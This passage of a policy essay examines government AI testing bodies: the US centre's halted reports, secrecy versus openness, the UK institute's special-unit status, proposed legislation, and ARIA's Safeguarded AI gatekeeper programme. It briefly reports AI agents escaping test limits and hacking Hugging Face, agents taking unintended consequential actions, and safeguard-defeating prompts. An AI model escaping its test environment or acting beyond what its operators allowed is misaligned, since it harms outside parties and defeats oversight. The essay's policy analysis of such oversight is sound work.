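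In October 2024 the Biden administration had already asked the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to work with the NSA on classified evaluations. The new order gave other agencies the lead. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. NIST now describes the center's evaluations of national security risks as "unclassified".

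Rivalry between agencies explains the pause at least as well as security does. The risk of misuse justifies withholding attack instructions, and perhaps the name of the model that is best at hacking. But Anthropic had already publicised Mythos's abilities, and anyone could download DeepSeek's models and test them. A short pause while officials worked out new rules would also be normal. The instruction reportedly applied to all model reviews, whatever they found, so it looks more like a struggle over who speaks for the government than an attempt to suppress a particular result.

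Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". His letter is evidence that the objection to the halt was not just partisan.

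### What has resumed

On 17 July, a little over five weeks after news of the halt, the center released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July on its title page but gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so staff were still editing it on the day of release. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. The center's list of publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

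Guidance and partnership work have also continued. NIST lists the draft on uplift studies, as well as practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. In October, Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark, made with the center. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was therefore too broad in saying that the center "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists no separate assessment of an American model since June, but it also lists none from the year before the halt.

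The center still publishes results for American models when it needs them for comparison. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report gives scores on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The administration had reportedly stopped publication partly out of concern about Mythos, but the center released this score for Mythos the next month.

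One innocent explanation for this pattern is that Z.ai and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so American testers don't need the companies' permission or risk losing access. Reports on Chinese models also suit an administration that wants to show America's lead. The published record is consistent with either explanation, or both.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Congress continued to ask about the halt. On 13 August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and to explain why it had removed documentation of the center's testing agreements. He asked for answers by 1 September. Transformer had reported that in May the department deleted, without explanation, part of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

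Khanna was also concerned that the center's reports no longer covered Chinese propaganda. In 2025 the center had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna was right that the coverage had changed. The GLM-5.2 report covers general abilities, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking. The administration has little apparent reason to suppress findings that embarrass China, so a lack of staff or a narrower focus on dangerous capabilities seems a more likely explanation.

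In a separate dispute, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy of the new testing framework, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

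The allegation that the framework might hide corruption is unproven. Still, the government needs a better reason to withhold the rules of a testing scheme than to withhold its results. The rules determine which companies must wait and who decides, and publishing them need not reveal any attack. Officials could remove any classified test material from the documents and release the rest.

### The case for secrecy

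The easiest reason to accept for withholding information is that it is hazardous. AISI's staff got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax, and nobody outside AISI needs the recipe to understand the result. The same applies to a prompt that defeats a safeguard, for as long as the prompt works.

The argument that publishing results could make developers stop cooperating is harder to answer. The center measured the full hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by testing versions without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face, and only the developers could supply those versions. If they stopped cooperating, a low score might mean only that the model had refused to try, and the government would know less about the most dangerous models.

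AISI has published unflattering findings about leading American models and kept its access, which suggests that companies tolerate a good deal of bad publicity. However, this evidence is one-sided, because outsiders can't count any findings AISI left out to keep companies friendly. An institute also can't learn how much more companies would accept if it only publishes what they already accept.

Keeping tests secret can make their results more trustworthy, because developers may train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it trailed by about 36 points. The tests measure different skills, so this does not prove that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, but a government that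 used only public tests could easily have overrated the model. NIST has extended the approach to a wider programme that will grade models on data it does not release (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The case for openness

Published results let other people find mistakes. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI warned that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing allowance. It also found that scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The center's two July reports give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in one and 24% in the other. The difference does not change the ranking of the models, but researchers outside the government could not have asked about it if the scores had been classified.

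Publishing test results also lets customers check what companies say about their own models. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a test the center had built, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Openness also helps with recruitment. The chance to publish partly makes up for lower pay, and a researcher who spends two years on secret tests has little to show a future employer. The halt probably made the American center less attractive to researchers, though no figures on applications show this.

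Public trust is harder to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues for independent evaluation on the grounds that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests run by companies or by evaluators they choose. That is an overstatement, given AISI's published work and some of the center's. But it is accurate for any model that a government has tested in secret, because the public then has only the company's account.

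### Redaction, delay and publishing the method

Redaction works well when the dangerous part is easy to separate from the rest. An institute can report that a safeguard failed after six hours and omit the prompts. Leaving out names is more questionable. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot that described how to make anthrax. This kept would-be attackers from choosing it, but also spared its developer embarrassment and left customers uninformed. The name could be published once the company had fixed the flaw.

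The Kimi K3 assessment mostly reports the best American models as a group, without naming them. They reached step 28.5 of the 32-step network attack on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. Four unnamed models had completed the attack in earlier tests. Withholding the names protects very little, because AISI had already published GPT-5.5's results on the same attack, and the GLM-5.2 report had named three American models and their hacking scores six days earlier. Companies may well prefer an average to a ranking, but an institute that withholds names for that commercial reason should say so.

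Delaying publication is better suited to flaws that a company can fix. Software security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, and then publish whether or not it has acted. The deadline prevents the company from postponing publication forever. AI safeguards are harder to repair than an ordinary software bug, since blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones that still work. An institute might therefore extend the deadline, but it would need to give a reason. Delay helps less with open-weight models, because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies and anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards.

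Test results can still be useful when they are published too late to help anyone decide whether to use a model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published tests of two open-weight models together with results from similar internal testing in 2025. Researchers can use such older results to measure how fast capabilities are growing.

Publishing methods without results carries little risk, and government lawyers are likely to find it the easiest option. NIST did this with its draft on automated benchmarks, and AISI has released its testing software along with dozens of evaluations. Other laboratories can improve the methods and run the tests themselves. But a hospital choosing between two AI systems needs to know how each performed, and only a few organisations have the access to repeat the most sensitive tests.

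The American center often does the reverse and publishes results from private tests. Readers can still check some of the reasoning if the center describes the test well. For example, its private test of cyber safeguards contains 30 malicious requests. If a model refused all 30, its true rate of compliance with similar requests could still be nearly 10%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 30 about 5% of the time. The center could give the number of questions in its biology test without revealing any of them, but it describes the test only as a selection of sensitive questions, so readers cannot make the same calculation.

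A public record of the results an institute withholds would help with the remaining cases. For each test, it could list the date, the general subject, who asked for the result to stay private, why, and when the decision will be reviewed. A few tests might be too sensitive to list. For the rest, Parliament or Congress could see whether security agencies, companies or ministers made most of the requests, and could question them about it.

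## Special units inside government departments

Even with a public record of withheld results, an institute's staff would still work for a minister who might want something withheld. AISI and the American center are in this position because both are special units, which belong to a department but are exempt from some of its routines. A government can create such a unit in weeks, without passing a law, and can withdraw the exemptions just as quickly.

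### How Britain set up its unit

When the British government announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, it said it had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Covid vaccines for Britain in 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce and reported to the prime minister, although the unit belonged to the business department. Her team of officials and people from industry ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

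The AI taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce's outside chair, prime ministerial backing and mixed team, but its task was different. The Vaccine Taskforce had a product to buy, companies wanted its orders, and everyone could see within a year or so whether it had succeeded. The AI taskforce wanted early access to companies' models and had little to offer in return except free testing.

The Frontier AI Taskforce says its chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. The head of an ordinary unit reports to a more senior official and may be several levels below any minister. If another team held up a contract, Hogarth could complain to the science secretary, and then to the prime minister. The drawback is that the science secretary must answer to Parliament for the unit even when the prime minister has chosen its priorities.

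Ollie Ilott, the director, knew how to use these connections. He came from running the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street, and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy. Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while Robert Oppenheimer directed the bomb laboratory. The comparison fits an arrangement in which an official deals with the government so that the scientists don't have to. But Ilott lacked Groves's wartime priority over other projects and mostly had to persuade people.

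When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to work there. The taskforce's first research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. This arrangement lets a scientist try government work without giving up a university career, but the institute gets only part of their time. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, helped to plan the research programme. The taskforce also formed partnerships with outside groups that already employed testers, which was much quicker than creating and filling permanent posts. Two founders of one of these groups, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the taskforce on secondment.

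The taskforce also needed information that only the intelligence agencies had. Its advisory board therefore included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, as well as AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano later joined the American institute.

### A start-up under ordinary rules

The taskforce could be "a start-up inside government" and still follow the same rules as everyone else, because much of the delay in a department comes from how officials work rather than from the rules themselves. The rules determine who must approve a purchase and what evidence they need, but rarely how long the papers wait on someone's desk, how many people comment first, or whether officials use the exceptions the rules already contain.

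A unit with the prime minister's support can go to the front of the queue for approvals. If a finance team approves ten cases a week and has thirty waiting, a new case would normally take about three weeks. Dealing with one urgent case first delays the other thirty by about half a day each, which hardly anyone will notice. But if urgent cases come to take up half the team's time, the thirty ordinary ones will take six weeks to clear. Priority treatment therefore works for a few favoured units, but it makes other teams wait longer.

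The Class Approvals for hiring and the technical allowance on top of ordinary salaries are more formal exceptions. They require permission, which can come with conditions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can also borrow resources that would take too long to buy. It says it now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

Staff remained fully subject to DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest and to the restrictions on jobs after they left. The prime minister also could not quietly overrule the accounting officer. In Britain, an accounting officer who considers spending improper or poor value can refuse to proceed without a written instruction from the minister, which the government normally publishes. So although a special unit can get its money faster, it cannot easily avoid explaining how it spent the money.

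In 2025 Hogarth compared AISI to "great startups within government" in an interview with Transformer, which reported that the government had deliberately freed AISI from much of Westminster's bureaucracy. That overstates AISI's freedom, because many of the rules still applied. AISI has access to ministers but no legal authority over the companies it tests, so its description of itself as combining the authority of government with private-sector agility also needs qualifying.

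A research unit should keep some routines even if it could drop them. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported such incidents. Approving a grant quickly saves time at little risk, but doing the same for an experiment with an agent that might get out of its test environment could harm people outside the institute.

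### Whether results earn freedom

Irving has the impression that good results bring a team more freedom, but *Reflections on AISI* gives no examples of freedoms that AISI gained.

The Class Approvals are the best-documented case of AISI earning more freedom. The Civil Service Commission checked how AISI hired people but did not assess the quality of their research. AISI earned this freedom by meeting the conditions and submitting its reports, which a bureaucratic culture usually does better than a research culture.

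The government has also given AISI more money and moved it closer to the prime minister. Irving mentioned that its results on Anthropic's Mythos model had received wide attention in the British and other governments, so its work may well have contributed to these changes. But AI had also become far more important to governments everywhere in the meantime, and a bigger budget does not necessarily bring more freedom. Irving wrote that the room for useful action had seemed to shrink for some years and had recently "expanded enormously". Changes that large probably have more to do with politics than with the institute's performance.

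Another difficulty is that AISI had the prime minister's backing before it had any results. Many units have probably received similar freedom, achieved little and closed, and their former chief scientists are less likely to write about it.

AISI has now worked under three prime ministers: Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. It has survived its first patron's loss of power to a rival party, but its ability to manage without any patron is untested, because it has always had allies close to the prime minister. Jade Leung advised Starmer while she was AISI's chief technology officer. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ilott leads an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet under Burnham. Leung advises the taskforce on security.

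Henry de Zoete, AISI's director since August, was Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the setting up of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had also founded a technology start-up and spent four years on the Cabinet Office's board. He left with Sunak, a Conservative, and returned two years later under a Labour prime minister. He still has access to Downing Street, which published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the day after they wrote it.

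AISI's protection may therefore depend less on one politician than it did in 2023, and more on people who helped build it and now hold senior posts. This protection is probably more durable, since such people can outlast a government. But they are few and know one another well. A prime minister who distrusted them could replace most of them within months.

The American center is a better test, because the administration that created it lost office in January 2025. The center's work continued, and according to Transformer people still widely believe that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The Trump administration still removed its director and halted its reports. Good results do little to protect a unit from people who don't want those results, or who want another agency to produce them.

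Success may reduce a unit's freedom. Few politicians cared who tested AI models until models such as Mythos alarmed them. Several White House officials then wanted a say in how the center worked. AISI's move towards the prime minister might have a similar effect, although there is no sign of that so far.

If AISI lost its patrons, it would keep its test software, its signed contracts and probably its hiring permissions for a while. Less formal advantages could disappear without anyone deciding to end them. An official who answered AISI's emails within an hour because Downing Street was interested could go back to answering within a week. The break-up of DSIT may already cause some trouble of this kind, because the Civil Service Commission gave the hiring permissions to that department.

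### Comparing the three organisations

The American center also calls itself a startup, but it has fewer of the features that made the British version work. It has no outside chair with a direct line to the head of government, and it formally reports to the director of NIST. It does have an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. It also takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, which select researchers twice a year. NIST still listed the programme in September 2026, when none of the center's teams was hiring.

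The EU AI Office is closer to an ordinary part of the EU's administration than to a special unit. It had well over 100 responsibilities in 2025, according to Transformer. It can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, but it could not use its enforcement powers over these models until August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

| Measure | AISI | American center | EU AI Office |
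|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 by November 2024 | At least six Chinese models covered in publications since September 2025, plus unpublished tests | No known public count |
| Flaws credited in developers' reports | Several in the reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None in those reports | None known |
| Influence on decisions | Helped to word the Seoul Commitments; ministers cite its tests | Little effect on the export controls of June 2026 | Can order changes and impose fines |
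| Retention | Changed director twice in about a year and lost its chief scientist | Lost two directors in about three months but kept its head of AI safety | Lost at least two people to AISI in 2025 |

The number of models tested is the least useful measure. The AI Security Institute's first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report*, came from tests of models that were already public, so the tests could not delay a launch. The American center's figure omits private tests of American models, which may be its most important work.

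The flaws that developers credit to testers in their reports are better evidence of quality, because a company has little reason to thank a tester for something it already knew. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the American center with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on the user's behalf.

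Finding nothing new in three models is weak evidence against a small organisation. Suppose AISI found six new flaws in those models, and the American center was equally good but had a sixth of the money. The center would find one flaw on average and, if flaws turn up independently, none about 37% of the time. It could also have found the same flaws as AISI a day later and received no credit.

AISI's influence is probably strongest on developers, which fix flaws its testers report. Its influence on ministers is harder to judge. Narayan told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He added that most recent models had gone well beyond that trend. These results helped him explain why the government was acting, but he might have acted anyway. Irving wrote that much of AISI's influence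 on policy happens behind the scenes, so outsiders cannot check it.

A good measure of influence is whether a test changed a decision. No such case is clearly documented for any of the three organisations. The American center had another opportunity when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it was only peripherally involved, as it was with the export controls.

Retention is difficult to compare because many of AISI's staff have two-year appointments. When they leave on schedule, the institute loses experience but has not necessarily done anything wrong. Some keep a connection, as Irving did by staying on as an adviser. ABC News mentions departures from the American center without giving a number. None of the three organisations appears to publish a turnover rate, which would be more informative than a list of well-known people who left.

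### Other explanations for the differences

Money could explain much of AISI's lead over the American center. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which gives it up to twice as much money per person. It also began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures that Transformer cited.

An organisation's legal powers affect how companies behave towards its testers. A developer that shows the EU AI Office an unfixed flaw may be giving evidence to an organisation that can fine it. AISI cannot punish anyone, which may be one reason companies give its testers access. A regulator could therefore receive few voluntary reports even if its testers are excellent.

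The American results are harder to interpret because the administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic, which made two of the three models in the comparison of credited flaws. The dispute could have affected what the company shared with the center or included in its own reports. General hostility from developers is unlikely to explain the results, because OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

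Comparing each organisation with its own past removes some of these problems. The American center stayed within NIST after January 2025, with no new legal powers and a budget that was still small, but it stopped publishing the separate assessments of American models it had produced under Biden. AISI also stayed in the same department after the 2024 British election, and its work changed little. The contrast suggests a special unit's independence depends heavily on the attitude of the government in power, though two cases are too few to tell how heavily.

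### Putting the British institute into law

Parliament could reduce this dependence by giving AISI a basis in law. ControlAI, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, points out that the government promised to do so in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. But when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

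The most modest version would be a law that establishes AISI, states its purpose and protects its right to publish. Ministers could then no longer abolish it by announcement, which would make its jobs more attractive to researchers who worry about the next election. But a law takes time to change, and a list of duties drafted in 2027 might be a poor fit for the AI systems of 2030. AISI has already changed its name and added new research subjects without a vote in Parliament.

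A stronger law would let AISI demand access to models. The committee that had complained, under its old name, about AISI's slow replies lists the lack of this power among ten gaps in the British system. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, incident reports, or action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety. If testers had a legal right to access models, they could publish criticism without worrying that the company would withhold its next one.

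The right might be difficult to use. As the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A developer could delay its launch in Britain instead of complying. It might also start giving AISI only what the law required. AISI says its close collaborations with companies give it privileged access to their development methods. Such access would be hard to define in a statute. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping the voluntary arrangements and allowing AISI to use the legal power only if they failed.

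ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator under DSIT, though the plan would need revising now that the government is breaking up the department. A regulator could act on its own findings, but its staff would also have to handle complaints, treat companies consistently and defend their decisions in court. Its researchers would probably spend more time on tests that could withstand a legal challenge and less on uncertain ideas.

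Some regulators combine testing with rule-making. ABC News cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets American safety standards. However, that agency can buy a car from a dealer and use an established test, whereas AISI needs the developer's help to test a model before release, and the methods for testing models are still changing.

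Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a new oversight body with enforcement powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). If the new body did the enforcing, AISI's researchers could go on advising and experimenting. But developers would expect AISI to pass on whatever they showed it to the enforcers, unless the law restricted this. The new body would also compete with AISI for the same few experts.

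Separating the scientists who supply evidence from the people responsible for decisions fits the business committee's view that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. AISI has worked on that principle since 2023, but nobody has had the legal power to make the decisions.

Ministers are under pressure to say what they will do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

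### Securing and moving the American center

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the American center a permanent place in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what the center received from Congress in 2026. It would also give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI.

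Making the center permanent by law would mainly help with job security, because an administration could no longer close it without Congress. Researchers might also be more willing to join. But permanent status alone would not stop a president from replacing the director or an official from delaying a report. Protecting the research would require other provisions, such as a fixed term for the director or a deadline for explaining to Congress why a report is secret.

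The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. He also withdrew an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million a year. The cap would give Congress control over an unusual hiring power, but it could also stop the center from hiring people it needs and can afford.

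The bill also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, perhaps to another Commerce Department office or into its own agency. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in an American company's product. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

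NIST has measurement scientists, experience in writing standards and a culture of taking uncertainty seriously, all of which would be hard to replace. A small center that left NIST would need its own hiring, purchasing and legal staff, or would have to rely on a new department unfamiliar with its work. A move to the War Department would make open publication harder and might put off researchers who object to military work. A separate agency within Commerce would avoid some of these problems, but its head would be closer to political appointees.

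The bill has made little progress since June. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees cleared over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### Evaluators inside companies and other new powers

Three newer proposals would go beyond securing the center and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

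| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Adam Schiff, a Democrat in the Senate | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
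| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill. Obernolte introduced the original on 23 July, with Trahan among the co-sponsors, to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

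FRONTIER and MONITOR would both rely on independent organisations for testing. These organisations could pay market salaries and hire without civil-service competitions, which would ease the government's recruitment problem. But officials would still need enough expertise to tell a good audit from a poor one, and they may gradually lose it if they only read other people's tests. Auditors might also go easy on developers who choose and pay them.

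Some of this may happen without legislation. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

MONITOR's licences would give test results much more weight than they have now, but would also create the pressure for a clear verdict that AISI has tried to avoid. An official who must approve or refuse a model by a deadline cannot leave the question open, and people will treat approval as a safety certificate whatever caveats come with it.

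The SAFE AI Act would change the testers' daily work most. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. They would no longer have to rush to test a model that arrived three days before launch. When a result looked odd, they could ask the engineers who built the model.

American bank regulators already station examiners in the largest banks, and rotate them so that they don't grow too close to the people they supervise. AI evaluators stationed inside companies would face the same risk, and might also be tempted by jobs there that could pay several times as much. Rotation would help, but it would also move evaluators just as they had come to understand a company's systems. Evaluators inside companies would see even more trade secrets than AISI's testers do now, so they could probably publish less.

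Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies, and paying each AISI's top technical salary of about $195,000, would cost $9.75 million a year, almost all of the American center's regular budget. The cap on technical experts in the AI Security and Innovation Act could also prevent the center from hiring that many, unless Congress changed it.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the center limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this to ban fully automated AI research. Researchers who had been measuring models would then advise on whether a company must slow down. Their findings would matter far more, and so would any attempt by a company or the White House to influence them.

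The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government would need much of that time to hire evaluators, vet them and agree on standards. Tarassenko estimates that developers would release four or five more generations of models before the evaluators started work.

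## Research bodies at arm's length from ministers

Evaluators stationed inside AI companies would still work for a minister. Governments that want more distance have put researchers in a separate agency, a university or a public laboratory, or have paid outside teams to do the work. The researchers usually gain freedom but lose some of the access that AISI gets from being part of the government.

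### From ARPA to ARIA

Britain modelled ARIA on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The United States launched ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union put the Sputnik satellite into orbit, and later renamed it DARPA, according to Frontier Economics' *R&D Moonshot*. In the ARPA model, a programme manager picks an ambitious goal, funds several teams to pursue it and has wide freedom to change course.

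James Phillips, a neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson in Downing Street, helped to design ARIA. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, he described how ARPA's director and a programme manager agreed to spend about $1 million on the forerunner of the internet after a 20-minute conversation. This was a single decision that turned out well, so it is better evidence of ARPA's speed than of its judgement.

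Labour, then in opposition, wanted the new British agency to have a set mission. Phillips thought this would defeat the agency's purpose, because the government could already give known missions to UK Research and Innovation, its main research funder. He argued that nobody in 1958 would have told ARPA to create the personal computing industry.

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* made ARIA a corporation separate from the Crown. ARIA appoints its own employees, who are not civil servants, so the civil service's rules on open competition do not bind it. The Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research that "carries a high risk of failure". If a project fails and MPs ask what the money achieved, ARIA's chief executive can cite this clause. The Act permits a high appetite for risk but does not require one, although ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, has written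 that it "mandates" one.

Ministers keep some control over ARIA by appointing the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, whom they can remove on any grounds they consider appropriate. They can block or remove an executive, or tell ARIA what to do, only in the interests of national security. Under these rules, a minister could not openly dismiss a chief executive for having worked at an unpopular company, as the White House reportedly did with Collin Burns. But the minister decides what national security requires, so a determined one could interpret the exception too broadly.

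The government cannot use the Act to dissolve ARIA before February 2032. Phillips told Statecraft that after ten years a minister could close it by signing a piece of paper, but the Act also requires the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Ministers could weaken ARIA more easily by cutting its funding, because the Act allows them to fund it but does not require it. Even so, ARIA's promise of freedom is more credible than a department's. Making such a promise credible was the difficulty in Aghion and colleagues' model.

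DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) lets ARIA, rather than ministers, choose its programmes. ARIA also controls what it announces and when. The American center, then called CAISI, had no such protection when officials halted its reports.

### Money, purchasing and pay

ARIA needed Treasury approval for only one business case to cover the whole of its first multi-year settlement. Phillips called it "essentially" empty, because it left ARIA's leaders to decide how many programmes to run and whom to hire. DSIT also agreed that funding novel or contentious research would not count as novel or contentious spending, which normally needs special approval. AISI has no such general exemption.

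ARIA is also exempt from the usual public procurement rules. The government wanted programme managers to quickly reach suppliers such as makers of new scientific equipment, according to a policy statement quoted by the ICO, the information rights regulator. The *Procurement Act 2023* kept the exemption, which ARIA shares with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. ARIA still runs competitions when it wants to compare ideas. ARIA (2025) listed one for a three-and-a-half-month, £1 million stage of its AI safety programme.

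The Treasury lets ARIA pay 24 senior people above the level that normally needs its approval. Twenty of these posts are for programme managers, scientists and unit heads, so ARIA can use the exemption for the people who direct research. The permission lasts ten years from September 2022, whereas AISI's appointments by exception last two years each.

ARIA is funded annually, and any grant it has not drawn by 31 March lapses, but its leaders do not treat unspent money as a failure. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) shows that it spent £152.3 million of an authorised £184 million that year, and describes stopping weak programmes as a way of getting value for money. A department that spent so much less than Parliament had approved might expect the Treasury to cut its next budget.

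### What Safeguarded AI set out to do

ARIA's main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed it and became its first programme director. In a thesis published in early 2024, he proposed that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that requires mathematical evidence of safety.

Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. People, perhaps with AI's help, first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour. The specification might require the controller to keep the chance of a blackout below one in 10,000. The AI then supplies a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the gatekeeper lets the controller operate only if the certificate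 passes.

One kind of certificate gives each state of the grid a danger score that is never negative. The AI must show that, from any state, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score. The chance of the score ever reaching a level *c* is then at most the starting score divided by *c*, by a theorem in probability. If the grid starts at 1 and every blackout has a score of at least 10,000, the chance of a blackout is at most one in 10,000. Such a score may be very hard to find but is much easier to check, so people do not have to trust the AI that found it.

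The guarantee applies only to the model of the grid, so if the model leaves out a faulty cable or the specification leaves out a way to cause harm, the proof can be correct and the system still dangerous. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann accepts that as AI writes more of the proofs, people will need to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

ARIA originally divided the work into three technical areas: the mathematical tools, the machine learning needed to use them, and applications. It funded 22 projects on the theory alone, including one at the University of Birmingham on certificates of the kind described above. The project leaders work at universities from Oxford to Tallinn, at small research organisations or independently. ARIA does not list each project's funding alongside their names.

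### How the programme changed

The machine learning area was to receive £18 million, almost a third of the budget. ARIA planned to give all of it to one non-profit, and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. According to ARIA's call for proposals, the winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, agreeing technical milestones with ARIA and sending it "light touch" quarterly reports.

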